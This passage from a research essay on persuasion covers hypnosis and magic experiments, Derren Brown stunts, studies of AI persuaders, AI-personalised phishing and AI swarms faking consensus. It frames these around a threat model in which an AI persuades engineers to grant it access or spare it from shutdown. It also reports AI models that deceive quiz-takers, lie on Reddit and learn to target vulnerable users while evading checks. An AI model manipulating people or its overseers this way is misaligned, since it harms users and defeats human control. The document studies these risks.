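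Six more students, who had not responded to hypnosis, pretended to be hypnotised. The hypnotist didn't know who was pretending, so he put the same pressure on everyone. All six pretenders attempted everything he asked. In a group that was neither hypnotised nor pretending, five of six attempted both acid tasks, but two of those five refused to handle the snake.

The next day the experimenter asked the hypnotised students to do the same things while awake, and they mostly refused. This is weaker evidence for the power of hypnosis than it looks, because this time his manner suggested that he didn't necessarily expect them to agree. When he gave another group of six awake students the impression that he expected them to refuse, three reached for the snake and only one attempted the acid tasks.

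Nearly all the students who complied said afterwards that they had felt safe. They assumed that responsible scientists wouldn't let anyone get hurt, so the snake must have lost its venom or the assistant would be able to duck. The experimenters had in fact taken precautions. When the researchers informally asked members of the university's staff, all of them refused even to take the coin out of the acid.

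The students seem to have kept their judgement and morals while also relying on the experimenter's. That trust still gave the experimenter considerable power. Someone who had the same trust but didn't deserve it could get people to do real harm while believing their actions were harmless.

The experiment had only six students in each group, too few to show that hypnosis adds nothing. The hypnotised students said they had felt more passive and less worried about the consequences than when awake. Orne and Evans said they hadn't settled whether hypnosis can make people do wrong. They doubted that any experiment could, because volunteers tend to assume that someone has made the task safe.

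The same doubt applies to a 2011 television programme in which the British mentalist Derren Brown apparently hypnotised a man into "assassinating" the actor Stephen Fry. According to the University of Birmingham, one of its psychologists devised a hard-to-fake test for the programme, in which the selected volunteer sat in iced water after a suggestion that it was comfortable. Such a test can identify someone who is unusually responsive to suggestion or very stoical. But the programme didn't compare him with people pretending to be hypnotised, so viewers couldn't tell whether hypnosis made him fire.

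### Choices that feel free

Mentalists can cheat, an advantage other persuaders lack. *What Can Magic and Science Tell Us About the Experience of Thought Insertion* notes that most demonstrations of putting a thought into someone's mind use a secret method that only imitates it. According to The Psychologist's *Using a cocktail of magic and fMRI, psychologists implanted thoughts* (2016), Brown argued in an early book that presenting tricks as psychology could be good misdirection. A mentalist's account of how he influenced someone is therefore part of the performance.

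Some of the influence is real, though. Magicians use the word "forcing" for steering a choice the spectator believes is free. In *Influencing choice without awareness* (Olson, Amlani and colleagues, 2015), a professional magician approached people on campuses and in the streets of Vancouver. He flicked through a pack of cards in about half a second and asked each person to choose one by sight, but he left one card in view for longer than the others. Of the 105 people in the analysis, 103 chose that card, and 91% of them said the choice had felt free. When the magician asked some of them for their reasons, eight mentioned the card's bright colour, though some of those eight had chosen a black card.

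All but one of the people the magician approached agreed to take part, so careful screening doesn't explain the result. But the forced card was probably the only one they could see clearly, and they had no reason to want a different one. The researchers also tested a computer version, which showed 26 cards in quick succession and kept one on the screen about three times as long as the rest. Participants chose that card 30% of the time, compared with about 4% expected by chance. The timing may have been less effective on the computer, or the magician's presence may have helped. Many forces sometimes fail, so magicians prepare another way to end the trick, and the audience seldom learns that anything went wrong.

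Jay Olson, the magician in that experiment, later led a study of the opposite illusion. Participants lay in a mock brain scanner and silently chose any two-digit number. In one task, the researchers told them that the machine would read the number, and in another, that it would put a number into their minds. Each time, a researcher seemed to write down the machine's number before the participant named theirs, and the two matched. *The Psychologist* suggests that the researcher secretly wrote the number after hearing it.

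The participants chose freely in both tasks, but when they thought the machine was influencing them, they felt less in control and took longer to decide. One described a voice "dragging me from the number that already exists in my mind". The participants were sceptical psychology students, and Olson told Splinter, in *Scientists tricked people into thinking a machine implanted thoughts in their brain*, that they had drawn the most reasonable conclusion from what they saw and heard. The researchers excluded a few people who doubted the machine's influence, so the results apply to those who believed the story.

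People in these studies didn't notice when someone was steering them, and they also felt steered when nobody was doing it. Testimony about persuasion is therefore less useful than it seems. A disciple who says "nobody pressured me" may be wrong, and so may a former disciple who remembers being unable to resist.

### One winner out of 7,776

In *The System* (2008), Derren Brown claimed to have a way to predict the winners of horse races, which his website describes as "foolproof". A woman named Khadisha received anonymous tips for five races, and all five horses won. She then borrowed money from her father, added her own savings and bet £4,000 on a sixth.

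*Derren Brown: System* (Walker, 2008) explains that Brown began with 7,776 people. He divided them into six groups and gave each group a different horse in a six-horse race, so one group was certain to win. He then dropped the five losing groups and repeated the process with the winners.

| After race | People who have won every time | Chance of such a run by luck |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,296 | 1 in 6 |
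| 2 | 216 | 1 in 36 |
| 3 | 36 | 1 in 216 |
| 4 | 6 | 1 in 1,296 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 in 7,776 |

Brown could be certain of having a winner, though he couldn't have known in advance that it would be Khadisha. In the same programme he tossed ten heads in a row on camera, which takes an average of 2,046 tosses with a fair coin and took him about nine hours of filming. He deliberately produced the same survivorship bias that affects the history of great persuaders.

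Khadisha wasn't being foolish. Suppose she had started out thinking there was only a 1 in 1,000 chance that the tipster could really predict races. Five wins were certain if he could, and had a 1 in 7,776 chance if he was guessing. After seeing them, she should have put the chance that he had a real system at about 89%. Her only mistake was to overlook the possibility that thousands of other people, whom she had no way to see, had received different tips. The scheme needs a long mailing list and separate messages for each group, but the tipster doesn't have to be eloquent.

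Her sixth horse lost. Brown then told her that he had changed his mind and backed another horse. Her betting slip showed the winner and was worth £13,000. Walker suspects that the production team had bet on every horse and switched the slip. He complains that this ending undid the lesson by making Brown look psychic.

### Casting by compliance

Brown's *Pushed to the Edge* (2016), which Netflix later released as *The Push*, tested whether social pressure could get someone to push a stranger off a roof. Thousands of people volunteered without knowing what the programme was about, according to The Spectator. Brown tested how readily they complied with others, secretly chose four, and told all the volunteers they had been rejected. In one test, he checked whether people would copy strangers who stood up or sat down whenever a bell rang. Wilkinson (2016), a trainee clinical psychologist who criticised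 the programme's ethics, compares it to Solomon Asch's experiments on conformity.

Two months later, Chris Kingston, one of the four, attended what he believed was a charity's launch party. Sherwin (2016) reports in *Derren Brown: Pushed to the Edge* that the stunt took four months to set up and used 70 actors, who played everyone he met. They began with trivial requests and eventually got him to hide what he thought was a dead body. On the roof, several people urged him to push a man to his death, but he refused. Each of the other three went through the same evening and pushed the actor, whose safety harness caught him.

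If the participants were genuine, three of the four did something terrible under pressure, which is disturbing. But Brown chose them from thousands because they were compliant, much as email scammers concentrate on the few who reply. Even among people this compliant, a sample of four is so small that the result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 20% to 99%. The four had also applied to appear on a Derren Brown programme a few months earlier, so some may have half suspected that nobody would really die.

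For *The Heist* (2006), Brown started with 13 people who had answered an advertisement for a motivational seminar. To help him choose four of them, he used a version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which an authority figure tells people to give someone electric shocks. Three of the four then robbed a security van with a toy pistol. Nobody knows what the people he turned down in either programme would have done.

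### What remains without the screening

Suggestion has real effects on some people. Whalley cites studies in which people's scores on hypnosis scales stayed fairly stable over 10 and even 25 years, which would be unlikely if they were just playing along on the day. Highly responsive people report that their arm rises by itself, or that they can't see or hear something in front of them.

The induction itself seems to strengthen people's responses moderately. In a discussion on the website Cosmic Pancakes, the hypnosis researcher John Kihlstrom cites an experiment that compared hypnosis with imagining the same things. The groups differed by 0.42 standard deviations, which would mean the average hypnotised person responded more strongly than about two-thirds of those who only used their imagination.

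A persuader can also steer small choices without anyone noticing, even among people approached on the street. It's much less clear that this works when the choice matters. In *Emulating Future Neurotechnology Using Magic* (Olson, Cyr and colleagues, 2022), 59 participants believed that a sham machine could read their preferences. It gave them made-up feedback about their attitudes to charity. Their stated attitudes moved toward the feedback, but their donations didn't. A study this small could have missed a modest effect on donations.

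So a mild version of level 4b already exists, because people can choose a playing card for reasons they don't understand. The dramatic version, in which someone acts against their own values, has appeared only where the persuader chose the person, or where the person had good reason to think nobody would get hurt. If an AI had to win over one particular engineer, there would be about a 15% chance, based on the Stanford figures, that the engineer was highly responsive to suggestion. Even a highly responsive engineer might refuse to do anything that seemed truly dangerous.

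## How far do the best human persuaders exceed the average, and where does AI stand beside them?

Stage hypnotists, con artists and cult leaders mostly choose whom they work on, so their results don't show how much better they are than ordinary people at persuading someone they didn't pick. A fair comparison would give good and average persuaders the same task, the same amount of time and randomly assigned listeners. Hackenburg and colleagues ran such a comparison and included AI persuaders. In four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations, most of them with a human or AI persuader.

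### The contestants

The first three experiments used the policy conversations described in the first section. A computer assigned participants at random to a person, an AI or the control conversation, and nobody told them whether their partner was human. The human persuaders came from four groups:

- 132 ordinary people from a survey website
- 87 winners of a four-round persuasion tournament, which selected the top tenth of 1,154 entrants
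- 56 elite debaters from the world championship circuit, who chose their issues, researched them in advance and competed for bonuses of £1,000
- 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who typically had about 10,000 conversations behind them, earned £140 an hour and received the issues a week ahead

For the second experiment, 43 of the debaters came back and trained with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's view, and read what the AI would have written in their place. The AI persuaders were commercial models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, instructed to persuade mainly by giving information.

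| Persuader | Effect, three experiments pooled | Effect or gap, first two experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points | |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 points | |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 6.0 points behind AI |
| Coached elite debaters | | 9.7 points (4.1 behind AI) |
| AI | about 13 points | 13.9 points |

The AI has two scores because the two columns come from different statistical models. The model for the right-hand column estimates the AI's effect separately in each of the two experiments, so it compares each group of debaters with the AI in the same experiment. The 13.9 is the average of the two estimates.

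In either model, the AI's lead over the elite debaters was larger than the debaters' 3.6-point lead over ordinary people. Despite having had thousands of conversations, the canvassers did no better than the tournament winners. But canvassers usually talk to people, and typing to strangers may have used little of what they had learned.

### How much do persuaders differ?

Individuals within each group seemed to differ very little. Hackenburg and colleagues put the standard deviation between persuaders at about 0.7 points across all the groups together. They used this figure for elite debaters because the debaters' own scores showed no differences beyond chance. If it is right, and ability follows a bell curve, about two-thirds of elite debaters would have a true effect between 7.6 and 9.0 points. No individual human did better than the AI.

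The tournament offers a check on this figure. When someone picks the best people from a large group, the expected gain is

gain = selection intensity × accuracy × spread

Selection intensity depends only on the fraction of people selected. In a bell curve, the top tenth average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean of the whole group. Accuracy runs from 0, for a contest that is pure luck, to 1, for one that ranks everybody perfectly. With perfect accuracy and a spread of 0.7 points, the winners should have beaten ordinary people by 1.75 × 0.7, or about 1.2 points, but they beat them by 2.5 points.

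Practice could explain some of the difference, since the winners had been through four rounds, although they learned only whether they had advanced. They also competed for cash prizes. And a four-round tournament favours people keen enough to finish it, who may simply have tried harder afterwards.

The true spread between persuaders could instead be wider. A spread of 1.4 points would explain the whole gap only if the tournament had ranked people perfectly, and it can't have. Each elite debater held about 18 conversations in the first experiment. Suppose that luck typically shifts the result of one conversation by 15 points. The average of 18 conversations would then be off by about 3.5 points, five times the supposed difference between one persuader and the next, so the tournament would often promote the wrong people. If its accuracy were 0.5, a gain of 2.5 points from selection alone would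 require a spread of nearly 3 points.

The researchers separately estimated that fewer than one in a thousand persuaders like the tournament winners would match the AI, which also suggests a wider spread, with a standard deviation of about 2 points. That is odd, because people who have all passed the same test should be more alike than people who haven't. The spread is evidently hard to measure and could be anything from almost nothing to about 2 points.

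This uncertainty leaves open whether AI has passed the best humans. The most gifted of eight billion people would be about 6.4 standard deviations above the average. If the standard deviation is 0.7 points, that person would score 4.7 + 6.4 × 0.7, or about 9.2, well below the AI and slightly below the average coached debater. If it is 2 points, they would score 17.5, well above the AI. So the AI out-persuaded everyone who took part, but somebody alive might still beat it.

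Coaching cut the debaters' deficit from 6.0 to 4.1 points, although the 43 who came back may have been the most motivated. If the narrow spread is right, the gain from a few hours of good feedback would be about as large as the gap between an average persuader and one in the top 0.5%, and preparation would matter far more than natural talent.

### Why star performers stand out elsewhere

Such small differences are hard to reconcile with everyday experience, in which a few people seem to sell, publish or win far more than everyone else. In *The Best and the Rest*, O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012) examined the output of 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. They found that it mostly followed heavy-tailed distributions, in which extreme performers are much more common than a bell curve would predict.

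The share of the total that top performers account for varies widely between fields. *How much does performance differ between people?*, a research review, reports that the top 1% account for anywhere from 4% to over 80%, with citations, income and media sales among the heavy-tailed cases. If persuaders' effects followed a bell curve with an average of 4.7 points and a standard deviation of 0.7, the top 1% would account for only about 1.4% of all the opinion change. A standard deviation of 2 points would raise this to 2.1%.

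Much of the difference comes from what researchers count. SHRM, an association for human resources managers, reports that O'Boyle and Aguinis counted professors' publications, entertainers' awards and nominations, politicians' re-elections, and athletes' scores and wins. Most of these counts build up over a career, and some depend heavily on circumstances. A politician with a safe seat can be re-elected for decades without changing many minds.

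Sales figures have the same problem, because they multiply several things together. In an invented example, two people sell the same product for a month:

| | Average seller | Star seller |
|---|---|---|
| Customers met | 50 | 100 |
| Share who buy | 10% | 15% |
| Average purchase | £1,000 | £2,000 |
| Total sales | £5,000 | £30,000 |

The star salesperson sells six times as much but is only one and a half times as likely to close a sale. Longer hours could explain the additional customers, and a richer territory could explain the larger purchases and some of the higher success rate. When advantages multiply like this, a few people end up with enormous totals even if nobody is exceptional at any one part of the job.

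An employer could find out how much of a seller's results come from the seller's own ability by swapping territories or assigning customers at random. The persuasion experiments did roughly this by giving every persuader randomly chosen partners, one conversation at a time. But the design also kept persuaders from using the skill good salespeople have in choosing whom to approach and when to give up. A star seller might therefore get unremarkable results in such an experiment and still have earned their sales through skill.

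Hackenburg and colleagues accept that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might have done better than the people they tested. But if persuaders differ as little as they seem to, a salesperson's high total sales aren't strong evidence of unusual power over any one customer.

### Winning by volume

The AI's advantage came mainly from how much it wrote. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the elite debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half to reply. In the second experiment, the researchers tested a version of the AI that wrote about 55 words per message and waited as long as a debater would. These changes made it 4.2 points less persuasive, practically level with the coached debaters.

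The slowed-down AI made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with 37 for the unrestricted one. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no clear difference in effect between human and AI persuaders. A 2025 study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, with 76,977 participants and 19 models, had already linked factual claims to persuasion.

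Participants' ratings fit this explanation. Restricting the AI lowered their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points each on a 100-point scale. Ratings of how well they felt understood and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell about half as much. Warmth didn't help the human persuaders much either. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders said they relied more on stories, the other person's values or careful listening than on facts, and these conversations were no more persuasive than the rest.

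The experiment can't show that the claims themselves persuaded people, because the restriction changed the length and speed of the AI's responses and the number of claims in them at once. More claims could also help in several ways. Each might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that appeals to a particular reader. People might also take a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing what is on it.

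Accuracy seemed to matter little. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims did. Participants were also very poor at noticing false claims, and the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether participants felt that their partner had lied (r = 0.05). Hugo Mercier's account of listeners as vigilant does not easily explain this. He would presumably answer that people check claims against what they already know, and few know much about the details of British policy.

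The chat rules also limited the human persuaders, who couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. People easily speak 150 words a minute, and competitive debaters often speak much faster, so a debater who met the same participants face to face could probably have made as many claims as the AI. The researchers point to studies in which political messages on video were only slightly more persuasive than the same messages in writing. But those studies kept the message the same, so they don't show what a person could gain by saying five times as much.

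Reading speed also limits this advantage. Six messages of 294 words come to nearly 1,800 words, which would take a typical adult more than seven minutes to read, and a conversation usually lasted about twice that, 14 minutes. A faster AI could write ten times as much, but nobody would have time to read it all in a conversation of that length.

### Honest and dishonest persuasion

Policy debates rarely have a correct answer, which makes it hard to tell whether a persuader has informed people or misled them. Schoenegger and colleagues' quiz experiment, described in the first section, avoids this problem. A later version of that research, *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2026), reports how well people and Claude 3.5 Sonnet steered quiz-takers toward right and wrong answers. The human persuaders earned money when quiz-takers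 chose the answer they were promoting.

| | Persuader argues for the right answer | Persuader argues for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers with no persuader | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| Correct answers with a human persuader | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Correct answers with the AI | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Persuasion rate, human | 26% | 11% |
| Persuasion rate, AI | 41% | 22% |

The last two rows apply the persuasion rate from the first section. Without a persuader, 70.2% of answers would have been right. The AI's deception lowered this by 15.1 percentage points, so it changed 15.1 / 70.2, or about 22%, of the would-be correct answers to wrong ones, twice the human rate. Both humans and the AI were better at leading people to the truth than away from it, but the AI's advantage over humans was larger for deception.

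The human benchmark was weak. Despite the money, the human persuaders wrote only about 14 words per question, compared with the AI's 70. A second model, DeepSeek v3, did no better than the human persuaders overall but was more successful at deceiving.

The AI's lead also shrank as the quiz went on. On the first question it was about 13 percentage points more likely than a human to persuade the quiz-taker, and it lost roughly a point with each further question, while human persuaders' success rate stayed the same. Nearly all of the decline came when the AI argued for wrong answers. Liu and colleagues found that after a quiz-taker had stayed at least 80% confident of the right answer while the AI argued against it, they went along with the AI 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%, whereas human persuaders saw no such drop.

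So people learn to discount a persuader they catch in a falsehood. The experiment made this fairly easy, because the AI had instructions to mislead on about half the questions. Quiz-takers would have had much less to learn from if it had been honest nine times and lied once, as in the example of the politician whose trusted AI slanders a human adviser.

The two research teams disagree about why AI wins. Liu and colleagues attribute part of Claude's lead to words that express extreme certainty, like "completely" and "totally". In the policy conversations, AI used fewer of these words than people did and still won, so a confident style can't be essential. It may matter more in a quiz, where each question is a simple choice and the quiz-taker wants to know which answer to trust.

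### An opponent who answers back

In both of these experiments, the persuader faced no opponent, whereas in a formal debate an opponent can immediately challenge a doubtful claim. In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) set Llama 3.1 405B, a model released in 2024, against 20 experienced human debaters in 100 written debates. Each side's identity was hidden, and five people judged every debate.

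The model won 51.2% of the time and ranked sixth out of 21 by average score. The judges generally rated it above the humans for presentation, including clarity and confidence, but no higher on most measures of substance, such as evidence and originality. They tended to move toward the side they thought had won, whether a person or the model had argued it.

This result is much less impressive than the AI's clear lead over elite debaters, surely in part because the model was older. The presence of an opponent probably mattered too. Making thirty-seven claims is less useful when a competent opponent can attack the weakest, as Rackham and Carlisle's skilled negotiators understood. Nobody seems to have separated the two explanations by testing a current model against world-class debaters who can answer it. The exact ranking is also uncertain, since the model met each human only about five times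 on average.

### Pennies for charity

People lose no money by changing a survey answer, so in the fourth experiment Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. The persuaders were Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised money for that charity from 2016 to 2023. The AI was instructed to explain what a donation would achieve in practice.

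Talking to the AI raised donations by about 21 pence compared with a control conversation, while talking to a canvasser raised them by about 7 pence. The AI increased the share of people who gave anything by 6 percentage points more than the canvassers did, and donors who had talked to it also gave more. Participants rated the AI higher on every measure, including how much it stirred their emotions and helped them plan what to do. Some of these ratings may just reflect a general feeling of having been convinced.

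The experiment gave the canvassers little chance to show their skill. In its real work for the charity, their firm raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors, about £36.50 each, by persuading people to give their own money. People may be much readier to give away a £1 bonus they have just received from a researcher. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), an article for the research organisation Forethought, argues that results for fractions of a pound may not carry over to real donations. The experiment is still the best evidence that AI's advantage can extend from opinions to behaviour, and the AI's threefold lead is too large to be chance.

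### Ten months later

In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again. Of those who had discussed policy, 2,782 rated the same proposals once more, five to ten months after the conversation.

| | Effect straight after the conversation | Effect 5 to 10 months later |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 points | 0.4 points (could be zero) |

About six-sevenths of the AI's effect had faded, and its lead over people had shrunk to 1.5 points. When participants in the donation experiment received another £1 four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect.

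It is a little surprising that any effect remained a year later. Participants who only wanted to please the researchers would have had no reason to give the same answer again. But an effect of 1.9 points wouldn't make much difference to anyone's life. A persuader who needs a decision today, such as a vote or a bank transfer, could use the full 13 points. Lasting loyalty would take repeated contact, which cult leaders and Father Coughlin had, and these experiments don't show what repeated conversations would add.

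### Where are the effects outside the laboratory?

Observers draw very different conclusions from the same results. Jack Clark called the results "definitive" in his newsletter (*Import AI 462*). He co-founded Anthropic, whose Claude models were the strongest persuaders. Linch uses a much broader definition of persuasion, which includes holding people's attention, building relationships and inventing ideologies, and judges that AI is still somewhere between the median human and the median professional. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, accepts that AI does better in experiments, but argues that nobody can point to the effects even though every political campaign and intelligence agency can now use such models.

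Older research was also less favourable to AI. Tadepalli describes a 2025 review of seven studies that found AI and people about equally persuasive on average. The results varied widely with the model, the topic and whether the AI held a conversation or wrote a single message. The newer experiments used stronger models in live conversations, which probably explains most of the change.

In one experiment outside the laboratory, researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. According to Linch, the accounts did better at this than about 98% of the forum's users. They also lied freely, and one posed as a trauma counsellor. The targets weren't paid, but they had come to the forum to be argued with, much as volunteers in a hypnosis show come forward to be hypnotized.

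Limited attention helps explain why the laboratory results coexist with a lack of visible effects. Suppose a campaign gets 1% of voters to spend a quarter of an hour discussing its policy with an AI that moves each of them by 13 points. Average opinion among all voters would shift by 0.13 points, too little for any poll to detect, and only about 0.02 points of that shift would remain some months later. The participants in these experiments had agreed to take part and earned about £12 an hour. They were also talking to strangers, and an AI might do worse against a friend or a doctor whom the listener already trusts.

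### A crowd at the wrong limit

According to the bell-curve argument, people held back by a limit should bunch together just below it. The elite debaters' scores did bunch together, but the AI scored about six points higher. Without the AI's result, a sceptic could reasonably have concluded that the debaters were close to the most anyone could achieve in a short written conversation. Their shared limit was apparently the speed at which people can think and type, and their listeners could be persuaded a good deal more.

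People could all be about equally persuasive and still be far below the limit of what is possible, which helps the case for superhuman persuasion. But they could also differ widely when the best are already near that limit. This weakens the argument from exceptional human persuaders, because the gap between Bill Clinton and the average politician is little evidence of how much more persuasive than Clinton it is possible to be.

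When held to human speed and length, the AI was about as persuasive as a well-coached person, so these experiments show no sign of the superior charisma Scott Alexander has in mind. Speed evidently matters a lot in written persuasion, at least on subjects that people know little about and have little stake in, although Narayanan and Kapoor thought it matters much less in most real-world tasks than in chess. An engineer who could shut an AI down would probably know the arguments already, and another 25 facts might not make much difference.

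## Can AI find susceptible people and surround them with apparent agreement?

In the experiments where AI out-persuaded elite debaters, it couldn't use two methods that cult leaders and con artists relied on: seeking out people who were easy to persuade, and surrounding them with others who seemed to agree.

### Adapting the message and choosing the person

A persuader can use information about people to adapt a message to each person (personalisation) or to decide whom to approach (target selection). Most research on AI doing this has tested personalisation, and the gains are small.

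*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, the 2025 study of 76,977 participants by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, tested three ways to personalise an AI's replies. The researchers told the AI what participants thought and why, trained models on conversations that came with personal data such as age and party, and trained a second model to pick the reply most likely to persuade each person. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, and no method added more than one point. Telling the AI to focus on facts and evidence added 2.3 points compared with a basic instruction.

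One reason may be that a conversation already adapts to the person. Someone who objects that a policy costs too much will get an answer about cost, whether or not the AI has seen a profile. In the same research, conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. Also, the personal data covered demographics and politics, not the loneliness or money troubles that con artists look for.

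Choosing the right people could matter far more than personalising the message. Suppose a message moves one person in 20 by 40 points and has no effect on the rest, so its average effect is two points. Personalisation that made it 5% more effective, about the gain in the 2025 study, would raise the average to 2.1. A persuader who could find the one in 20 and talk only to them would move each listener by 40 points. Experiments that assign listeners at random can't detect this kind of gain.

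### Phishing with personal details

Phishing emails trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent harmless imitations to about 7,700 university staff, who knew a test was coming but not when. For the personalised emails, software searched the web for each address, summarised what it found and used the summary to write the message. Heiding et al. (2026) ran a similar test on 101 volunteers.

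| Share who clicked | University staff (Czybik and colleagues) | Volunteers (Heiding et al.) |
|---|---|---|
| Generic email | 3.9% | 12% |
| Personalised by AI | 10.0% | 54% |
| Personalised by people | 24.2% | 54% |

AI-personalised emails clearly beat generic ones in both studies, but they matched human-written emails only in Heiding et al.'s. Czybik and colleagues used small models that run on a single graphics card, while Heiding et al. used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading commercial model of 2024. Heiding et al. also gave the AI more detailed profiles than the human experts had, so the tie doesn't show that the AI wrote as well as the experts. With only about 25 people in each group, Heiding et al. could easily have missed a difference of 20 points.

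AI emails cost less per click even where people write better ones. Czybik and colleagues needed nearly 12 hours to write 100 personalised emails by hand, which at $20 an hour comes to roughly $10 per click. The AI's emails cost about 3 cents each, or 30 cents per click.

More information about a person didn't always make the AI's emails more effective. About 6% of the staff who had the most public information about them clicked on the emails, compared with 12% to 13% of those who had less. When the models had a lot of material, their emails strayed from the facts about the person. People with a large public profile may also be warier of strangers' emails.

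In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 American workers to rate AI-written emails that they knew were simulated phishing. The emails used four levels of detail, from the name of the workplace up to a coworker and a shared project. With each extra level, the odds that people said they would click rose by 28%. If 20% said they would click at the lowest level, about 34% would say so at the highest. But wrong or vague details made people suspicious.

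### Can AI tell who is susceptible?

Public posts may reveal a divorce, a move or a lost job, the kinds of turning points that Lofland and Stark found among converts. In conversation, people also show how lonely they are and whether they check what they are told. Romance-baiting operators already use their first few chats to sort targets, and an AI could hold many more such chats.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, found that a model can learn to pick out susceptible users without being instructed to. They trained a small chatbot to earn good ratings from simulated users, some of whom talked about problems such as drug use. Only 2% of these users gave good ratings when the chatbot encouraged harmful behaviour. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour only in those users and to give everyone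 else ordinary advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language detected no change.

The simulated users may have been easier to tell apart than real people, because another AI had written their backgrounds and implied that the vulnerable ones were gullible or dependent. The result held without these explicit hints, but the users were still artificial. *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader* (2025) found that models used more unethical tactics when they knew a target's weaknesses, but it studied what models try rather than how well it works on people. Nobody seems to have tested whether an AI can predict which real people it can persuade.

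Such predictions are hard when susceptible people are rare. Suppose 1% of people would fall for a certain fraud, and an AI flags 80% of them but also 10% of everyone else. Out of 10,000 people, it would flag 80 who would fall for the fraud and 990 who wouldn't. That list would include over seven times as many susceptible people as a random list of the same size, but more than 90% of the people on it wouldn't fall for the fraud. Guesses based on age may be no more accurate. When researchers sent AI-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers, about 11% clicked, according to Digital Watch's *Generative AI enables rapid phishing attacks on older users*.

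Herley describes a further problem for scammers. They need to find many victims to learn how to recognize them, but they can't find many until they know how. AI eases this problem because its conversations cost so little that it can fail thousands of times and learn from the failures.

Susceptibility may also depend on the situation. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) found that how readily people complied with similar requests depended on cues such as authority and urgency. A scammer with a list of names might therefore contact a susceptible person at a time when they are less likely to comply, whereas an AI in daily contact with that person could wait for a better moment.

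### When filtering stops paying

Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan argue in *LLMs and Phishing*, a 2023 essay published on Schneier on Security, that scammers' main constraint is the work of turning replies into payments, because they have never been short of replies. That is why a far-fetched email could be more profitable than a believable one in the earlier example, where each false lead wasted $20 of effort.

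Only that cost changes in the table below. The scammer still emails a million people, of whom 100 would pay $2,000. The believable email draws replies from 90 of those 100 and from 10,000 other people. The far-fetched email draws replies from 50 of the 100 and from 100 other people.

| Cost of each false lead | Profit from the believable email | Profit from the far-fetched email |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | −$20,000 | $98,000 |
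| $8 | $100,000 | $99,200 |
| $0.02 | $179,800 | almost $100,000 |

Once a false lead costs less than about $8, the scammer no longer gains by driving doubters away. He can even profit from spending weeks answering their objections, just as cheaper courtship would let romance-baiting scammers pursue people they now drop. Manish Goregaokar similarly says in Complex Systems' *LLMs and the economics of Evil, Inc., with Manish Goregaokar* that people who felt safe because they would never fall for a Nigerian prince scam should expect better scams.

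Heiding et al. estimated that fully automated phishing would earn more per hour than AI phishing with human help, because the human improvements weren't worth the time they took. But they left out the time needed to turn a click into money, the step that Schneier and Raghavan consider the bottleneck.

False leads may never become almost free, because some of them can report the scam. If one in 50 did so, and each report cost the scammer $500 in closed accounts, a false lead would cost $10 on average and the far-fetched email would be the better choice again. Scammers who run tens of thousands of accounts probably lose much less than $500 per report, so this deterrent depends on platforms closing whole networks at once.

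Attempts that take little time or money could also help a persuader who needs only one of several people to agree. If 20 engineers could each give an AI the access it needed, and each had an independent 5% chance of agreeing, there would be a 64% chance that at least one agreed. In practice, the first engineer to refuse might warn the others.

### A crowd with a single author

Other people's opinions are usually evidence. Suppose a reader thinks a claim is equally likely to be true or false, then sees five strangers endorse it, each of whom is twice as likely to endorse a true claim as a false one. The reader should now put the chance that the claim is true at 97% if the five judged independently, but leave it at 50% if one operator wrote all five endorsements and would have written them whether or not the claim was true.

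Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025) that groups of AI accounts could produce such false agreement on a large scale. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying what they post, adapt to people's reactions, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. Older networks of fake accounts mostly repeated the same material on a schedule. A swarm's agents could join opposing communities and write in each one's style, making it seem that people who normally disagree had reached the same conclusion.

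It is uncertain how strongly people would respond to apparent agreement from AI. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) reviews experiments on conformity to machines. One robot version of Asch's conformity experiment found no significant effect, while another found that people did conform. A third study found that children went along with robots but adults tended to resist. In another experiment, people's liking for a topic changed more when they watched a robot persuade a second agent than when the robot spoke to them directly. Con artists used the same effect when they let a mark watch their accomplices win.

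People can see that a robot is a machine, and participants in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024) knew they would be talking with one, three or five AI agents. The agents in a swarm would pretend to be human. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), people were less willing to adopt ideas from partners they believed were AI, but this reluctance weakened when AI agents made up a large part of the group.

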